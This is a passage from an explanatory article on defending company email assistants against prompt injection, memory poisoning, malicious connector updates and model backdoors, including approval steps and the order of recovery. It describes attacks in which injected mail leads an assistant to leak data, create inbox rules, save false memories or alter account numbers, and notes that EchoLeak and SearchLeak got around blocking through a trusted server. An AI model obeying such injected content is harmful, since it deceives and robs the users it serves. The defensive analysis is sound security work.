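Restricting what an assistant can do removes one capability from the lethal trifecta that a data thief needs. The firm could let the manager's assistant draft messages but not send them, or let it send messages only to addresses in the supplier database. It could also stop the assistant from creating inbox rules, which would prevent a malicious email from redirecting future mail or hiding future alerts.

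Microsoft says it deterministically blocks known ways of leaking data, such as external images and certain links. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got around restrictions of this kind through a trusted server. Blocking therefore covers only specific routes, and data can still leak through one the company has overlooked.

Defender can also inspect agents that run on a user's own computer. According to Microsoft's documentation, it checks the user's request, each action before the agent carries it out, and the data that comes back. These checks can block a harmful action that the email filter did not catch. A softened draft or altered account number involves no unusual action, so they have little to detect in those cases.

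Where neither detection nor a technical limit is enough, Microsoft relies on the user's approval, which it calls a potentially very effective protection against leaks and unintended actions. Its example is Copilot in Outlook, where the user must approve the draft and send it. Few people noticed an attack in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which suggests that a general request to check the output is much weaker than required approval.

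Approval would work better if the software showed users the details that matter. Before a payment request went out, it could display every recipient, including hidden copies, and compare the account number with the one in the firm's supplier records. The comparison needs no language model and would catch a changed number every time, unless the attacker had also altered the records. Both steps have to happen after any connector has finished with the message, or a connector like postmark-mcp could add a recipient later.

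### Reviewing memories and suppliers

A firm can apply the same idea to memory by requiring approval before the assistant saves anything learned from outside mail. The request should show the source, because "Save from supplier's email of 3 March: accepts rises of up to 5%" would alert the manager, while the same note labelled as a user preference might not. Approving every note would soon be tiresome, so the firm could require approval only for notes about payments, contacts, security and negotiating positions.

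Periodic review can catch harmful entries that approval misses. An entry is easier to judge if the software records when the assistant saved it, which message it came from and which later notes drew on it. An expiry date would also limit the damage. A preference saved in March that lapsed after 60 days could not affect the June draft, unless the assistant had repeated it in a newer note.

Connectors need checks after installation as well as before. A firm that examined an early, harmless version of postmark-mcp and then accepted updates automatically would still have installed the malicious one. It could instead stay on the version it has reviewed and examine each update before installing it. A firm that asked Postmark would also have learned that the company had not published the package.

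Most customers can't inspect a model's training data, but they can ask the supplier where the data came from and whether the supplier screens or rewrites suspect examples. They can also run planted-alert tests whenever the model changes. If an assistant switches between several companies' models, each model needs these tests.

### Recovery after poisoning

If the firm discovers in July that the assistant saved the supplier's false claim in March, the firm needs to do more than delete the entry, and the order of the remaining work matters.

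The firm should first stop the assistant from sending mail and running in the background, then copy its memory, logs and settings for investigators. Staff need to remove the original email from the mailbox and the search index before they delete the false memory, because otherwise the next background run could save it again.

Some logs can help trace the source of an attack. According to Microsoft, when Copilot reads a malicious file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, Defender can mark the interaction as a detected injection and identify the file. Defender can mark only the attacks it detects, so an unmarked interaction may still be malicious.

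The staff then have to find notes that the assistant based on the false one, such as the April record about the packaging order. Restoring the memory from a copy made in February is more reliable than searching for them, but it also erases four months of genuine preferences and commitments, which the manager would have to check and enter again.

Cleaning the memory does not undo what the assistant has done. The firm needs to look for forwarding rules, unfamiliar connectors and changed account numbers, and replace any password the assistant may have exposed. It should also review the messages and payments approved since March and phone the suppliers concerned. If the cause was a backdoor, the behaviour will continue after the memory is clean, and the firm will need a different model.

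### Whether the problem can be solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. It compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form meant for ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. A language model has no firm internal boundary between commands and data, so the same fix is not possible. The agency advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

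Microsoft similarly describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of how the models work. CaMeL and FIDES are designed on the assumption that the model may be fooled, so they put the security rules in ordinary software around it, where programmers can enforce them. The case for security by design is strongest for leaks and misdirected messages, because a firm can state in advance who may receive what.

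No comparable rule exists for a fair summary or a suitably firm draft. A summary has to change when the supplier's email changes, so the software cannot forbid the email from influencing the summary. It would need to distinguish a legitimate influence, such as a higher price, from an illegitimate one, such as a reassurance that the accounts department has approved the new bank details. That requires judging what the text means, so the software would again depend on the fallible model. For a change of bank details, the manager still has to read the original messages and phone the supplier.
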